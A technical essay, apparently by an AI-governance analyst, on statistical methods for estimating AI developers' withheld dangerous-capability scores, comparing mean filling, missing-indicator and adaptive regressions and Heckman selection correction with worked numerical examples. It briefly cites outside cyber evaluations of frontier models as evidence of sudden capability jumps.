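The theorem is less useful for choosing a form for a particular table, because its limits on the bias are loose. With 20 inputs, the proven limits are 20L² for the static form and 100L² for the affine form, though a regression that always predicted 0 would have a bias of at most L². The affine form can't have more bias than the static form, because it becomes the static form when all its corrections are 0. An analyst therefore has to choose by testing the forms on known scores.

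Bertsimas and colleagues limit overfitting with a penalised regression called ElasticNet. Instead of minimising the squared error alone, it minimises

average squared error + λ₁ Σ|coefficient| + λ₂ Σ coefficient².

The λ₁ penalty can set a weak coefficient to exactly 0, and the λ₂ penalty shrinks large ones. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalties by fitting the regression on part of the data, checking it on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out.

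Bertsimas and colleagues also vary the penalty between coefficients. If only three of 20 models lack a security score, the correction for its absence rests on those three models, however many others are in the table. A correction should therefore be penalized more heavily when its input is rarely missing. They describe the penalty as proportional to how often the input is missing, which taken literally does the opposite. An analyst writing new code should use the heavier penalty for rarely missing inputs.

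### The adaptive intercept also fills the gaps

The adaptive intercept is the most practical form for a small table, and in the experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues it did about as well as the affine form. It is also a way of filling gaps, as a small rearrangement shows:

Ŷ = b₀ + Σ_j [w_j(1 − M_j)X_j + b_j M_j] = b₀ + Σ_j w_j[(1 − M_j)X_j + M_j(b_j/w_j)].

The last bracket equals X_j when the input is present and b_j/w_j when it is missing. So the method fills each missing value in column j with μ_j = b_j/w_j and then applies an ordinary linear regression. Unlike impute-then-regress, it fits the fill-in values and the weights together to predict the target.

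The fill-in value μ_j may not be a plausible score. If b_j is 8 and w_j is 0.02, then μ_j is 400, even on a test with a maximum score of 100. This can happen when the score is a weak predictor of the target but its absence is a strong one. If w_j is exactly 0, μ_j is undefined, though the regression still works. μ_j is therefore not a reliable estimate of the input score the developer withheld.

### An example with eight models

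Eight invented models have input scores of 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 90. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's target score equals its input score. Developers withhold every input score above 60, but the analyst knows all eight target scores. The analyst therefore has five complete rows and three rows with target scores of 70, 80 and 90 but no input scores.

The observed inputs average 40. If the analyst fills the three gaps with 40 and fits a line, the slope is correctly 1, but the intercept is 15 instead of 0. The three high targets all have an input of 40, so they raise the line without changing its slope.

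The adaptive intercept fits Ŷ = b₀ + w(1 − M)X + bM. The least-squares solution is b₀ = 0, w = 1 and b = 80, so the fill-in value is b/w = 80.

| Models | True target | Predicted after filling with 40 | Predicted with an adaptive intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 20 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Reported 60 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Withheld (three models) | 70, 80, 90 | 55 for each | 80 for each |

Mean filling puts the withholders at 55, although they average 80, and overestimates every reporter by 15 points. The adaptive intercept is exact for reporters and right on average for withholders. Its root-mean-square error over the eight models is 5 points, compared with 20 for mean filling. It can't distinguish the three withholders from one another, so it still underestimates the most capable model by 10 points. Other inputs, such as a coding score, could help distinguish them.

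This is a simple case of a result in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021). When the target is a linear function of one input and the highest values of that input are missing, the best fill-in value is the average of the missing values. Mean filling instead uses the average of the observed values, which is too low.

This kind of withholding makes the blank cells easier to predict than random gaps would. If the gaps were random, a missing score could be anything from 20 to 90, and the best single guess (55) would have a typical error of 23 points. Here a missing score can only be 70, 80 or 90, and the typical error is 8 points. When a developer always withholds high scores, an analyst who knows enough of the target scores can infer that a blank means a high score.

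A more flexible regression can make mean filling work somewhat better. With plenty of data, it could learn that an input of exactly the mean indicates a missing score. That fails here because one model really did score 40, the mean. Four models would have an input of 40, with targets of 40, 70, 80 and 90, and the regression would predict their average, 70, for all of them. Filling the gaps with an impossible score such as −1 would distinguish missing scores from real ones, but a straight line would then give very inaccurate predictions.

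Penalties shrink the adaptive intercept's corrections for missing scores, which moves its predictions back towards those of mean filling. If the analyst centres the input column on 40 and applies a λ₂ penalty strong enough to halve the correction for a missing score, the prediction for withholders falls from 80 to 67.5, and the prediction for reporters is 7.5 points too high. An analyst worried about underestimating dangerous models should check how much the penalty has shrunk these corrections.

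### The missing-indicator method

Analysts already commonly used the adaptive intercept, under the name "missing-indicator method". The analyst fills each gap with a constant, usually the column mean, and adds a column that is 1 where the score was missing and 0 elsewhere. Bertsimas and colleagues present their regressions as an extension of this method.

Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Missing Indicator Method* that, with one input, the extra column leaves the slope unchanged and moves the prediction for a missing score to the average target of the models that lack it. That matches the example, where the slope is 1 with or without the column and the prediction for withholders goes from 55 to 80. The paper's set-up centres the target on its overall average and doesn't fit an intercept. On the eight models, this would still give 80 for the withholders but would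 make the predictions for reporters 15 points too high, so the regression needs a free intercept as well as the indicator.

Van Ness and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, indicators don't make a linear regression less accurate when scores are missing completely at random and the gaps are unrelated to the target. In a small dataset, however, many useless indicators cause overfitting. Van Ness and colleagues therefore keep an indicator only if a significance test links it to the target. In the eight-model example, the withholders' targets average 40 points more than the reporters', which passes the usual test (p is about 0.01). A 20-point difference with the same scatter would fail (p is about 0.10), and the analyst would drop the indicator. With so few models, it seems better to keep an indicator when there is outside evidence of withholding, even if the test is inconclusive.

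Medical researchers have argued for years over whether the method suits clinical prediction, and *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports that they still have no consensus. Some object that it can bias the estimated effect of each input, but that matters less when the goal is only prediction. For evaluations, the more serious objection is that what a missing evaluation implies about a model's capability can change.

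### When the target scores are missing too

In the example, the value 80 comes entirely from the withholders' target scores. If the developers had withheld those as well, the analyst would have five complete rows in which the indicator is always 0, so the data would not determine b. Statistical software would typically drop the indicator or set its coefficient to 0 and still return an estimate for a model with a blank input. That estimate would be 0 if the input column were on its raw scale, or 40 if the analyst had centred it, and neither number would reflect any evidence about withholders.

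The error is harder to notice when only some developers publish. If only the developer of the model with a true score of 70 published its target, the method would set b to 70. Its estimates for the other two models, whose true scores are 80 and 90, would be 15 points too low on average. The regression would fit all six known targets perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem.

Catoire and colleagues' result on missing inputs also covers only models whose target is known (M_Y = 0). A developer with an alarming model may well withhold both its security-knowledge score and its exploit score, and correcting for that requires an explicit assumption about the unpublished targets.

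### When the reason for a gap changes

Now suppose all eight targets are known, and a ninth developer skips the input test because it lacks the money to run it. Its model would have scored 30. The method still predicts 80, because every earlier gap came from a developer hiding a high score. That estimate is 50 points too high. Mean filling would have given 55, which is closer.

The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose instead that the three models with blank inputs are older than the test and have targets of 20, 30 and 40. The adaptive intercept then fits 30 for a blank, so if a developer later withholds a score of 90, the method predicts 30. This could easily happen with a real score table, where many gaps belong to old, weak models.

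In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) used the name "missingness shift" for this problem, where the relation between inputs and target stays the same but the process that creates the gaps changes. They proved that the best predictor using missingness indicators is still the best one in the new setting if the gaps are independent of the inputs, or depend only on inputs that are never missing. The result applies to a screening rule based on a coding score that every model has, but not to the withholding of high scores.

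Regressions without indicators can fail too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two inputs carry identical information, but the first is nearly always missing from the data used for fitting, so the regression puts almost all its weight on the second. Later data nearly always lack that second input, and the regression then does no better than guessing the average target. Something similar could happen when developers replace one coding benchmark with another. The affine form could help by raising the weight on whichever benchmark is present, but only if enough earlier models were evaluated on the newer one.

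Most of their paper deals with data in which a blank looks the same as a zero. They found that a regional healthcare provider's records showed 40.5% of tested adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when the true figure was between 75.7% and 90.3%, probably because many people were vaccinated elsewhere. Score tables can have the same problem, since a model can really score 0 on a hard exploit test. The analyst should therefore keep a separate record of which scores are missing before filling the gaps with zeros.

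Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, measured the damage in a simulation of 20,000 patients, about half of whom lacked a measurement for reasons related to their risk of illness. Groenwold fitted several models and judged them by the c-statistic, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who falls ill above one who doesn't (0.5 is no better than chance).

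| Gaps when the model is used | Missing indicator | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same cause as before | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Random | 0.541 | 0.663 |

The indicator model did better while the cause of the gaps stayed the same, but it was close to useless once the gaps became random. The result for imputation probably overstates how well it would work in practice. Imputation scored the same as a model with no missing data, apparently because Groenwold's imputation used the outcome to fill the gaps, which a real forecaster couldn't do. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the indicator model did badly once the gaps became random.

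Groenwold was mainly worried that once doctors know a missing test counts as a sign of good health, they may change which tests they order, so that a missing test no longer indicates good health. Developers could react similarly if a regulator announced that it would treat a blank security score as 80. The developer with a 70 would do better to publish. That would leave withheld scores of 80 and 90, which average 85, so the developer with an 80 would have a reason to publish too. The regulator might welcome the extra scores, but its fitted value of 80 would soon be out of date. Developers could also run an easier version of the test, which would fill the blank without providing the missing information.

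The meaning of a gap can also differ between developers at the same time. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of clinical prediction methods, warns that models that use indicators for missing data may not transfer to settings with different rules for taking measurements. AI companies' testing and reporting practices differ at least as much as hospitals' measurement practices do. A missing result provides little information about a particular model if its developer describes no dangerous-capability tests at all, as was the case with DeepSeek in late 2025, and more if the developer usually reports the test.

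Newer methods try to make predictions less sensitive to such changes. *MIRRAMS* (2025) describes how to train a model to keep information about the target and discard the rest, so that it can be used on data whose gaps follow an unknown distribution. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) reduces a model's reliance on inputs that are likely to be missing. According to the paper, a change in the gaps may still hurt performance, and missing indicators may do better when the gaps are informative. Ignoring the gaps keeps a method from being misled by them but also prevents it from using them to detect withholding.

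For a small score table, it is better to use separate indicators for gaps with different causes. One could mark gaps with a documented innocent cause, such as a test that did not exist yet, and another could mark unexplained gaps. This adds an extra coefficient per input, and fitting each indicator requires some models with that kind of gap and a known target. The eight-model table has no innocent gaps, so the analyst can't use it to estimate a correction for the ninth developer. If the analyst knows that the ninth developer's gap was due to money, the best estimate from that table is the average target of all eight models, which is 55.

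When the cause is uncertain, the analyst can weight the two estimates by the probability of each cause. If concealment and lack of money are equally likely, the expected score is the average of 80 and 55, which is 67.5. It is better to report the 80 and the 55 as well, because a regulator may need to act on the higher score, and an email to the developer might settle which score applies.

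## Choose between the two methods on held-out scores

In the eight-model example, the adaptive intercept easily beat mean filling. But the example favored the adaptive intercept, because developers withheld only high scores and the analyst knew every target. With a real table, the analyst should hide some known scores and choose the method that predicts them better. In such comparisons on other kinds of data, neither method was always better.

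### The comparison by Bertsimas and colleagues

Bertsimas and colleagues began with artificial data. They generated ten inputs from five hidden factors, so each input carried a good deal of information about the others. The target depended on five of the inputs, plus noise. The relation between those inputs and the target was linear in half the experiments and came from a small neural network with random weights in the other half.

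They then deleted between 10% and 80% of the input scores but none of the targets. In some experiments every input score had the same chance of going missing, and in the rest they deleted the highest scores in each column, which statisticians call censoring. They fitted each method on 40 to 1,000 rows and measured R-squared on 5,000 new rows.

| Method | Random gaps, linear | Random gaps, non-linear | High scores missing, linear | High scores missing, non-linear |
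|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive linear regression | 0.558 | 0.354 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| Joint filling and regression | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.631 | 0.514 |
| Mean filling, then regression | 0.533 | 0.397 | 0.562 | 0.469 |
| Chained equations, then regression | 0.556 | 0.424 | 0.457 | 0.340 |

The joint method extends the adaptive intercept to non-linear regressions. It starts by filling the missing values in each column with the column's mean, then repeatedly fits a regression and adjusts the filled-in values to reduce the prediction error.

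If the target scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error when high scores are missing and the relation is linear would be about 12 points for adaptive regression, 13 for mean filling and 15 for chained equations. When the gaps are random and the relation is non-linear, the order reverses, but all three errors would be between 15 and 16 points. Choosing the wrong method therefore adds more error when developers withhold high scores.

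### Why the ranking changes

One reason is that adaptive regression fits extra coefficients for the missingness pattern. These help little when scores are missing at random, but when high scores are missing, the pattern strongly predicts the target.

Chained equations remove that clue. They are fitted to the scores that remain, which are the low ones, and fill each gap with a value that looks like any other score. Mean filling preserves some of the clue, because a regression built from decision trees can pick out the rows that contain exactly the mean. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas et al.) concludes, assuming unlimited data, that fill-in values should be conspicuous for prediction but unbiased for estimating the parameters of a distribution.

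The other reason is that adaptive regression was always linear, whereas impute-then-regress could choose between a straight line and several tree-based regressions after filling in the missing values. This difference has little to do with missing scores, but it put adaptive regression at a disadvantage whenever the true relation was curved. When values were missing at random and the relation was non-linear, adaptive linear regression trailed mean filling by 0.043, but the joint method, which could also use trees, trailed it by only 0.008. Most of the 0.043 shortfall therefore seems to come from fitting only straight lines.

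### Results on real data

Bertsimas and colleagues also collected 63 public datasets with real gaps, 46 of which had a real outcome to predict. On these outcomes, mean filling (0.596) and the joint method (0.595) tied for best, followed by chained equations (0.584). Adaptive linear regression scored 0.506, barely better than ignoring every input that had gaps (0.500). The paper's appendix describes a "small edge" for the adaptive linear models on real outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

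The problem may be smaller for someone predicting a test score than the poor result suggests. About two-thirds of the real outcomes were yes-or-no classifications, and Bertsimas and colleagues report that their adaptive linear models did better at predicting quantities. The averages also mix R-squared with a different measure for the classifications.

In another experiment they kept the real inputs, generated artificial targets from them, and moved the gaps between rows so that high values went missing. This imitates withholding, but adaptive regression scored only 0.536 to mean filling's 0.532, each with a standard error of 0.004. Even when every input that mattered was prone to gaps, the scores were 0.465 and 0.454, with standard errors of about 0.02. Adaptive regression's large advantage on artificial data seems to require heavy, consistent withholding, and AI developers may or may not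 withhold results that way.

### When crude filling is good enough

Mean filling does better in these experiments than its reputation suggests, and a theorem helps explain why. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that almost any method of filling gaps leads to the best possible predictions if a flexible enough regression is then fitted to unlimited data. The result holds for every kind of missingness, including when developers withhold a score because it is high.

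The idea of the proof is easiest to see with three inputs. A complete row can lie anywhere in three-dimensional space. If one input is missing and is filled in from the other two, the filled rows lie on a surface. Rows with two inputs missing lie on a curve, and rows with all three missing share a single point. Two of these surfaces usually cross only along a line, so a filled row's position shows which inputs were missing. A flexible regression can then learn a separate rule for each missingness pattern, as the most flexible form of adaptive regression does.

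This takes a lot of data, because the prediction may have to jump as a row moves onto one of the surfaces. A straight line can't make such jumps. An analyst with 20 usable models can't rely on the theorem.

Le Morvan and colleagues also show that good guesses for the missing inputs don't guarantee good predictions. Suppose an analyst learns the relation between inputs and target from complete rows, then applies it to a row in which one missing input has been replaced by its expected value. The prediction will be too low by roughly

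½ × curvature × variance,

where the curvature is the second derivative of the target with respect to the missing input, and the variance measures how uncertain that input is given everything else. A negative result means the prediction is too high.

For example, suppose a model's exploit score is its security-knowledge score squared, then divided by 100. The security-knowledge score is missing and is equally likely to be 40 or 80. The exploit score is then either 16 or 64, which averages 40. Filling the gap with the mean security-knowledge score, 60, gives an estimate of 36, which is 4 points too low. The formula gives the same difference, since half the curvature of 0.02 times the variance of 400 is 4.

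This error is a problem for dangerous capabilities. If scores on a hard exploit test stay near zero for most models and then climb steeply, the curvature is positive where the climb begins, and careful filling will underestimate the scores of models in that range. The logit transform doesn't fully solve this, because the analyst still has to convert the estimate back to a percentage.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, used 19 datasets to measure how much predictions improve when missing values are guessed more accurately. They deleted 20% or 50% of the inputs at random, filled the gaps in four ways, and fitted three kinds of flexible regression, with and without missingness indicators. They compared the accuracy of the fill-in values with the accuracy of the final predictions.

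Improving the R-squared of the fill-in values by 0.1 typically improved the R-squared of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a tree-based method and the strongest of the three, switching from the worst way of filling to one of the best raised the R-squared of the predictions by about 0.0075. The benefit was even smaller when high values were more likely to be missing. Without indicators, better filling made two of the three regressions slightly worse on average, probably because the more realistic values were harder to tell from measured ones.

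Indicators helped even when the gaps were completely random and so carried no information about the target. This is surprising because Van Ness and colleagues had proved that, with plentiful data, indicators make no difference to a linear regression in that case. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator works as a switch, which lets a flexible regression make sudden jumps that are otherwise hard to learn. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the indicators within each row, which preserved how many inputs were missing but not which ones.

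The choice of filling may still matter for an analyst with a small score table. Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested flexible regressions on ordinary tabular datasets, some with tens of thousands of rows, and found that better filling improved predictions more reliably when the target was a linear function of the inputs. A straight line fitted to 20 models can also do little to correct a badly filled score.

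### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

No published study appears to compare impute-then-regress with adaptive linear regression on dangerous-capability scores. The closest is Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison of methods on ordinary benchmarks, in which BenchPress and simpler regressions performed almost equally well. It doesn't settle the question, because they hid scores at random and neither of the leading regressions used the fact that a score was missing as evidence. Only one of their 12 methods, a small neural network, received the missingness pattern as an input. It didn't make their top 15, but neural networks are poorly suited to such a small table.

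The reasons for the change in ranking should still apply to AI models. Adaptive regression should do better if developers consistently leave out high scores and the analyst knows the targets for some of the models whose scores were left out. Any linear method will do worse if the relation is curved.

The sizes of the differences don't carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The published R-squared values are averages over 49 sample sizes, only four of which were 100 rows or fewer, and dangerous-capability tests seldom have scores from as many as 40 models. The artificial rows were also independent of each other, whereas AI models come in families from a few developers, and twenty models from four companies provide less information about reporting habits than twenty models from twenty companies. Finally, the cause of the gaps in the artificial data never changed between fitting and prediction,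 so missingness shift could not harm the adaptive method.

### Why random hiding flatters a method

An analyst could run the missing comparison on a real score table, but the usual design, which hides known scores at random, would make almost any method look good. The table would still contain other models from the same family and stronger models released later, so the method would only have to interpolate. A regulator asking about a new frontier model usually needs a prediction for a model stronger than any in the table.

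In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this matters in a related problem, predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with at least 84 models. In one experiment they chose the models for fitting and testing at random. In the other they fitted the methods on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%.

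| Method | Error on similar models, in points | Error on stronger models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on those questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Prediction with a correction from the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was much better than a simple average on similar models but about three times worse on stronger ones. Even with 200 questions, its error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the simple average's had fallen to 2.0.

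The method in the last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting, held up because it checks its own predictions. It uses the older models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then adjusts:

estimate = average on the n questions run + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the questions run),

where N is the number of questions in the benchmark. If the predictions are all 10 points too low because the model is unusually strong, the error cancels in the subtraction. But the method needs some real answers from the test in question. An analyst who has only a system card with a blank cell can't use it.

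Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more realistic test of BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they kept only older models in the data, revealed a few of the model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure is much too low, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Take a model with 25 known scores. With ten revealed, the median of the 25 errors is the third-smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted. With five revealed, it is the eighth-smallest among 20. Part of the apparent improvement from 9.20 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting more zeros, and a fair comparison would leave out the revealed scores. Extra scores probably still help substantially, but these medians don't show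 by how much.

The revealed scores were also chosen at random. In practice, developers choose which scores to reveal, and they might reveal ten flattering ones that all measure much the same thing.

### A jump that no fit would have predicted

Testing on newer models helps only if the relation between scores continues as before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a counterexample in December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. The tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra, with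 a twelfth run lost to an infrastructure fault. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose an analyst had only zero scores on this network for GPT-5.6 Sol and several weaker models. Any regression fitted to those scores would predict zero for GPT-6 Astra, whatever its other scores, so neither filling the gaps nor adapting to them would have helped. The regression's held-out error would also have been zero, because the analyst could hide only zeros.

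Other tests showed a large but less abrupt change. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the success rate on complete attack workflows rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a set of hard challenges using real systems, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in that set.

On a long attack, steady progress can appear as a jump in the pass rate, because the model has to complete every stage. AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model succeeded at each step independently and couldn't retry, it would have a 3% chance of finishing with a 90% success rate per step, and a 72% chance with 99%. This only illustrates the effect, since real models can retry and find other routes. Still, partial results contain information that a pass rate leaves out. AISI reported that Claude Mythos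 Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The number of steps completed, where an evaluator publishes it, is a better target for a regression than the share of complete successes.

### A test that would settle the choice

A fair test would use a score table with several dangerous-capability columns, hide known scores in different ways, and compare both methods on the same hidden scores.

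| Which target scores to hide | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| A random selection | The best case, with gaps unrelated to capability |
| Those of all models released after a certain date | Prediction for new and mostly stronger models |
| Those of models below a cut-off on a screening test | Prediction for models that a developer's testing rule excludes |
| The highest ones, or each with a probability that rises with the score | The damage from withholding |

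For the second row, the analyst should remove everything else published after the date, except the new models' own input scores. Otherwise the method learns from information that nobody had at the time.

Hiding only targets would not test the case that adaptive regression was designed for, so the analyst should also hide high input scores, first while keeping all the fitting models' targets and then while hiding the highest targets too. Adaptive regression should do best in the first case. In the second, it lacks the evidence it needs, and both methods will probably give estimates that are too low. A further run should fit the methods on one kind of gap and test them on another, to measure how much missingness shift reduces their accuracy.

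Both methods should use the same inputs, the same transform and a linear regression, so that the test doesn't repeat the mismatch between linear and tree-based models. The analyst should set any penalties using only the fitting data. Reporting each method's coverage is also useful, since some regressions leave the hard cells blank.

A single average can't summarise the results, because underestimates matter more than overestimates here. At least three measures are needed:

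- Average error is the mean of |Y − Ŷ|, which shows general accuracy and, unlike the median, reflects large misses.
- Error in the dangerous direction is the mean of max(Y − Ŷ, 0), which counts only underestimates.
- The rate of missed crossings is the share of models truly at or above a safety threshold that the method places below it.

An invented example shows how far these can disagree. Five models have the true scores below, and the threshold is 50.

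| True score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 26 |
| 35 | 36 | 41 |
| 48 | 47 | 53 |
| 55 | 48 | 59 |
| 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Median error | 1 | 5 |
| Average error | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Error in the dangerous direction | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Missed crossings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Method A has lower median and average error, but it places one of the two dangerous models below the threshold. Method B places both above it but raises one false alarm, for a model whose true score is 48. A regulator would probably prefer B. False alarms are worth reporting too, because a method that always predicted 100 would never miss a dangerous model.

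Missed crossings are rare, so the test needs many crossings. If a method misses none of five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper 95% limit). If it misses none of 20, the limit falls to 14%. The analyst will have to combine results from several dangerous-capability tests to get that many. Resampling whole developers is also a better way to calculate the uncertainty than resampling single models, because models from one company tend to produce similar errors.

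### Scores from outside evaluators

Hiding published scores can only imitate withholding. When a developer really did withhold a score, the best ground truth is an independent evaluator's result on the same test.

AISI's own cyber tests on open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, provide some outside scores. Some of these models' developers publish no dangerous-capability results at all. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is another source. Before looking up each score, the analyst should write down a prediction based on what was public at the model's release.

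Outside evaluators often use different software from developers and put more or less effort into drawing out a model's abilities, so their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to omission. Tests that both parties ran can help separate the two effects. Suppose outside scores average 4 points above the developers' scores on shared tests, and 12 points above the predictions on omitted tests. Selective omission or other failures of the method would then account for the remaining 8 points or so.

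Evaluators also choose which models to test, and they may prefer the ones that worry them. If so, the omitted tests they run will tend to have alarming results, and the comparison will make omission look more harmful than it usually is. An evaluator that tests every major release avoids this problem.

### A rule of choice

Until someone runs such a test, the analyst has to choose based on the conditions under which each method should work. The analyst should first check whether the table contains target scores for models that omit the input in question. If it contains none, the data can't show what an omission implies, so adaptive regression has no advantage. The analyst should then fill the gaps or predict the target directly by matrix completion, and treat the estimate as a likely underestimate if withholding is plausible.

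If some of those targets are known, the choice then depends on whether developers still omit the input for the same reason. A company that has left out its security score for three models in a row, under an unchanged policy, is a good candidate for adaptive regression. A new developer, a new safety framework or a newly retired test is a reason to distrust the old pattern. In those cases, filling without indicators is safer, though it can still mislead.

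Sample size determines how much adaptation the table can support. Suppose n models have known targets, k of them lack a particular input, and the regression's errors have a standard deviation of σ. In the simplest case, where the omission is unrelated to the other inputs, adding an indicator improves the average prediction only if the true difference between omitters and reporters is larger than

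σ × √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

With 20 models and errors of 10 points, the difference has to exceed about 6.3 points if there are three omitters, or 4.5 if there are ten. If the analyst has no reason to expect a difference that large, the indicator will probably add more noise than information.

The next table combines these conditions. The sample sizes are rough judgements, since no study has measured them on dangerous-capability scores.

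| Known targets | Omission habits stable, and some omitters' targets known | Habits changing, or no omitters' targets known |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Matrix completion, with an adaptive intercept for one input as a check | Matrix completion |
| About 20 to 100 | Adaptive intercept with two or three inputs | Fill a few well-covered inputs, then a linear regression |
| Several hundred | Flexible regression on filled inputs, with indicators | Flexible regression on filled inputs, without indicators |

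Few dangerous-capability tests will reach the last row soon. In the first two rows, running both methods takes little work. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of a safety threshold, the analyst should report both and state which assumption about the missing scores makes them differ.

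## Measure how far the estimate moves if unfavourable results were left out

Filling the gaps and the adaptive regression of Bertsimas and colleagues both learn only from models with known target scores, so neither can correct for developers withholding target scores because the scores were high. The analyst can still work out how large the error might be and whether it would change the conclusion.

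### The size of the error

Suppose a group of models have identical input scores, and their exploit scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If developers publish only the results below 50, the published scores average 42 and the withheld ones 58. A regression fitted to the published scores then predicts 42 for every model in the group, which is 16 points too low for a typical withheld model.

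The general formula takes a few lines. Let e be a model's true score minus the score that the true relation predicts from its inputs, and let σ be the standard deviation of e. Let u be the developer's reluctance to publish, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between u and e. Both are normally distributed. The developer publishes when u is below a cut-off a, so the published share is p = Φ(a), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution and φ is its density. Among published models the average reluctance is

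E[u | u ≤ a] = (1/p) ∫ u φ(u) du = −φ(a)/p,

with the integral running from −∞ to a. Among unpublished models it is φ(a)/(1 − p). Each unit of reluctance goes with ρσ points of e on average, which gives

- published scores: ρσφ(a)/p below the true relation;
- unpublished scores: ρσφ(a)/(1 − p) above it;
- the gap between them: ρσφ(a)/(p(1 − p)).

If developers publish half of the results, a is 0 and φ(a) is 0.399. With σ = 10 and ρ = 1, the published scores lie 8 points below the true relation and the unpublished scores lie 8 points above it, a gap of 16 points. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the gap falls to 8 points, and the results explain a quarter of the variation in developers' reluctance to publish. Other factors, such as cost or security concerns, explain the rest.

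The table gives more cases, all with σ = 10. The last column is the root-mean-square error the analyst would get by hiding published scores and predicting them with a well-fitted regression.

| Share published | Correlation ρ | Published scores lie below by | Unpublished scores lie above by | Gap | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.1 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 1 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
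| 80% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 4.7 |

Withholding high scores makes the held-out error look smaller. The error would be 10 points if developers published every score, but it falls to 6 if they withhold the top half, because the remaining scores are closer together. An analyst could therefore report a typical error of 6 points while underestimating the withheld models by 16. Collecting more published scores wouldn't help, since they would all come from the same lower half.

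In the 95% row, the fitted line is only about one point too low, but the rare withheld result lies nearly 22 points above it. So even though Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of strategic reporting across developers, a good overall record is little protection against badly underestimating a single missing result.

The correction depends on why the new model has no score. If nobody has tested it yet, it is a draw from the whole population, and the correction is only the amount in the third column, which is 8 points in the half-published case. If its developer has a result and withheld it, the correction is the whole gap of 16 points.

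These figures assume that a developer's reluctance to publish a result depends on how surprising it is. A developer might instead withhold every score above a fixed level, such as 60. Models with expected scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 under the true relation would then have published scores averaging 39, 47, 52 and 55. On a graph of the published scores, exploit-writing ability would seem to level off as models improved, even though it was rising steadily.

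### Heckman's selection model

Economists have a standard method for this problem. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated the bias as the result of omitting a variable from a regression, and showed how to estimate that variable and include it. He applied the method to women's labour supply, where economists see wages only for women who have jobs.

The method uses two equations. One describes which results appear:

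publish if γ₀ + γ₁X + γ₂Z + v > 0.

The other describes the scores, which the analyst sees only for published results:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + e.

X is an input score, Z is something else that affects publication, and v is everything about the decision that the analyst can't see. The errors v and e are jointly normal with correlation r. If developers hide high scores, r is negative, because v measures willingness to publish where u measured reluctance. The average published score is then

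β₀ + β₁X + rσλ(t), where t = γ₀ + γ₁X + γ₂Z and λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

The last term is the correction. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is large for models whose results seldom appear and close to zero for models whose results nearly always do.

The analyst first fits a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to all the models, including those without published scores, to predict which models have one. The analyst then computes λ for each model with a published score and regresses those scores on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates rσ. The predicted score for a model that nobody has tested is β₀ + β₁X. For a withheld result, the analyst adds −rσφ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)) to this prediction, which raises it when r is negative.

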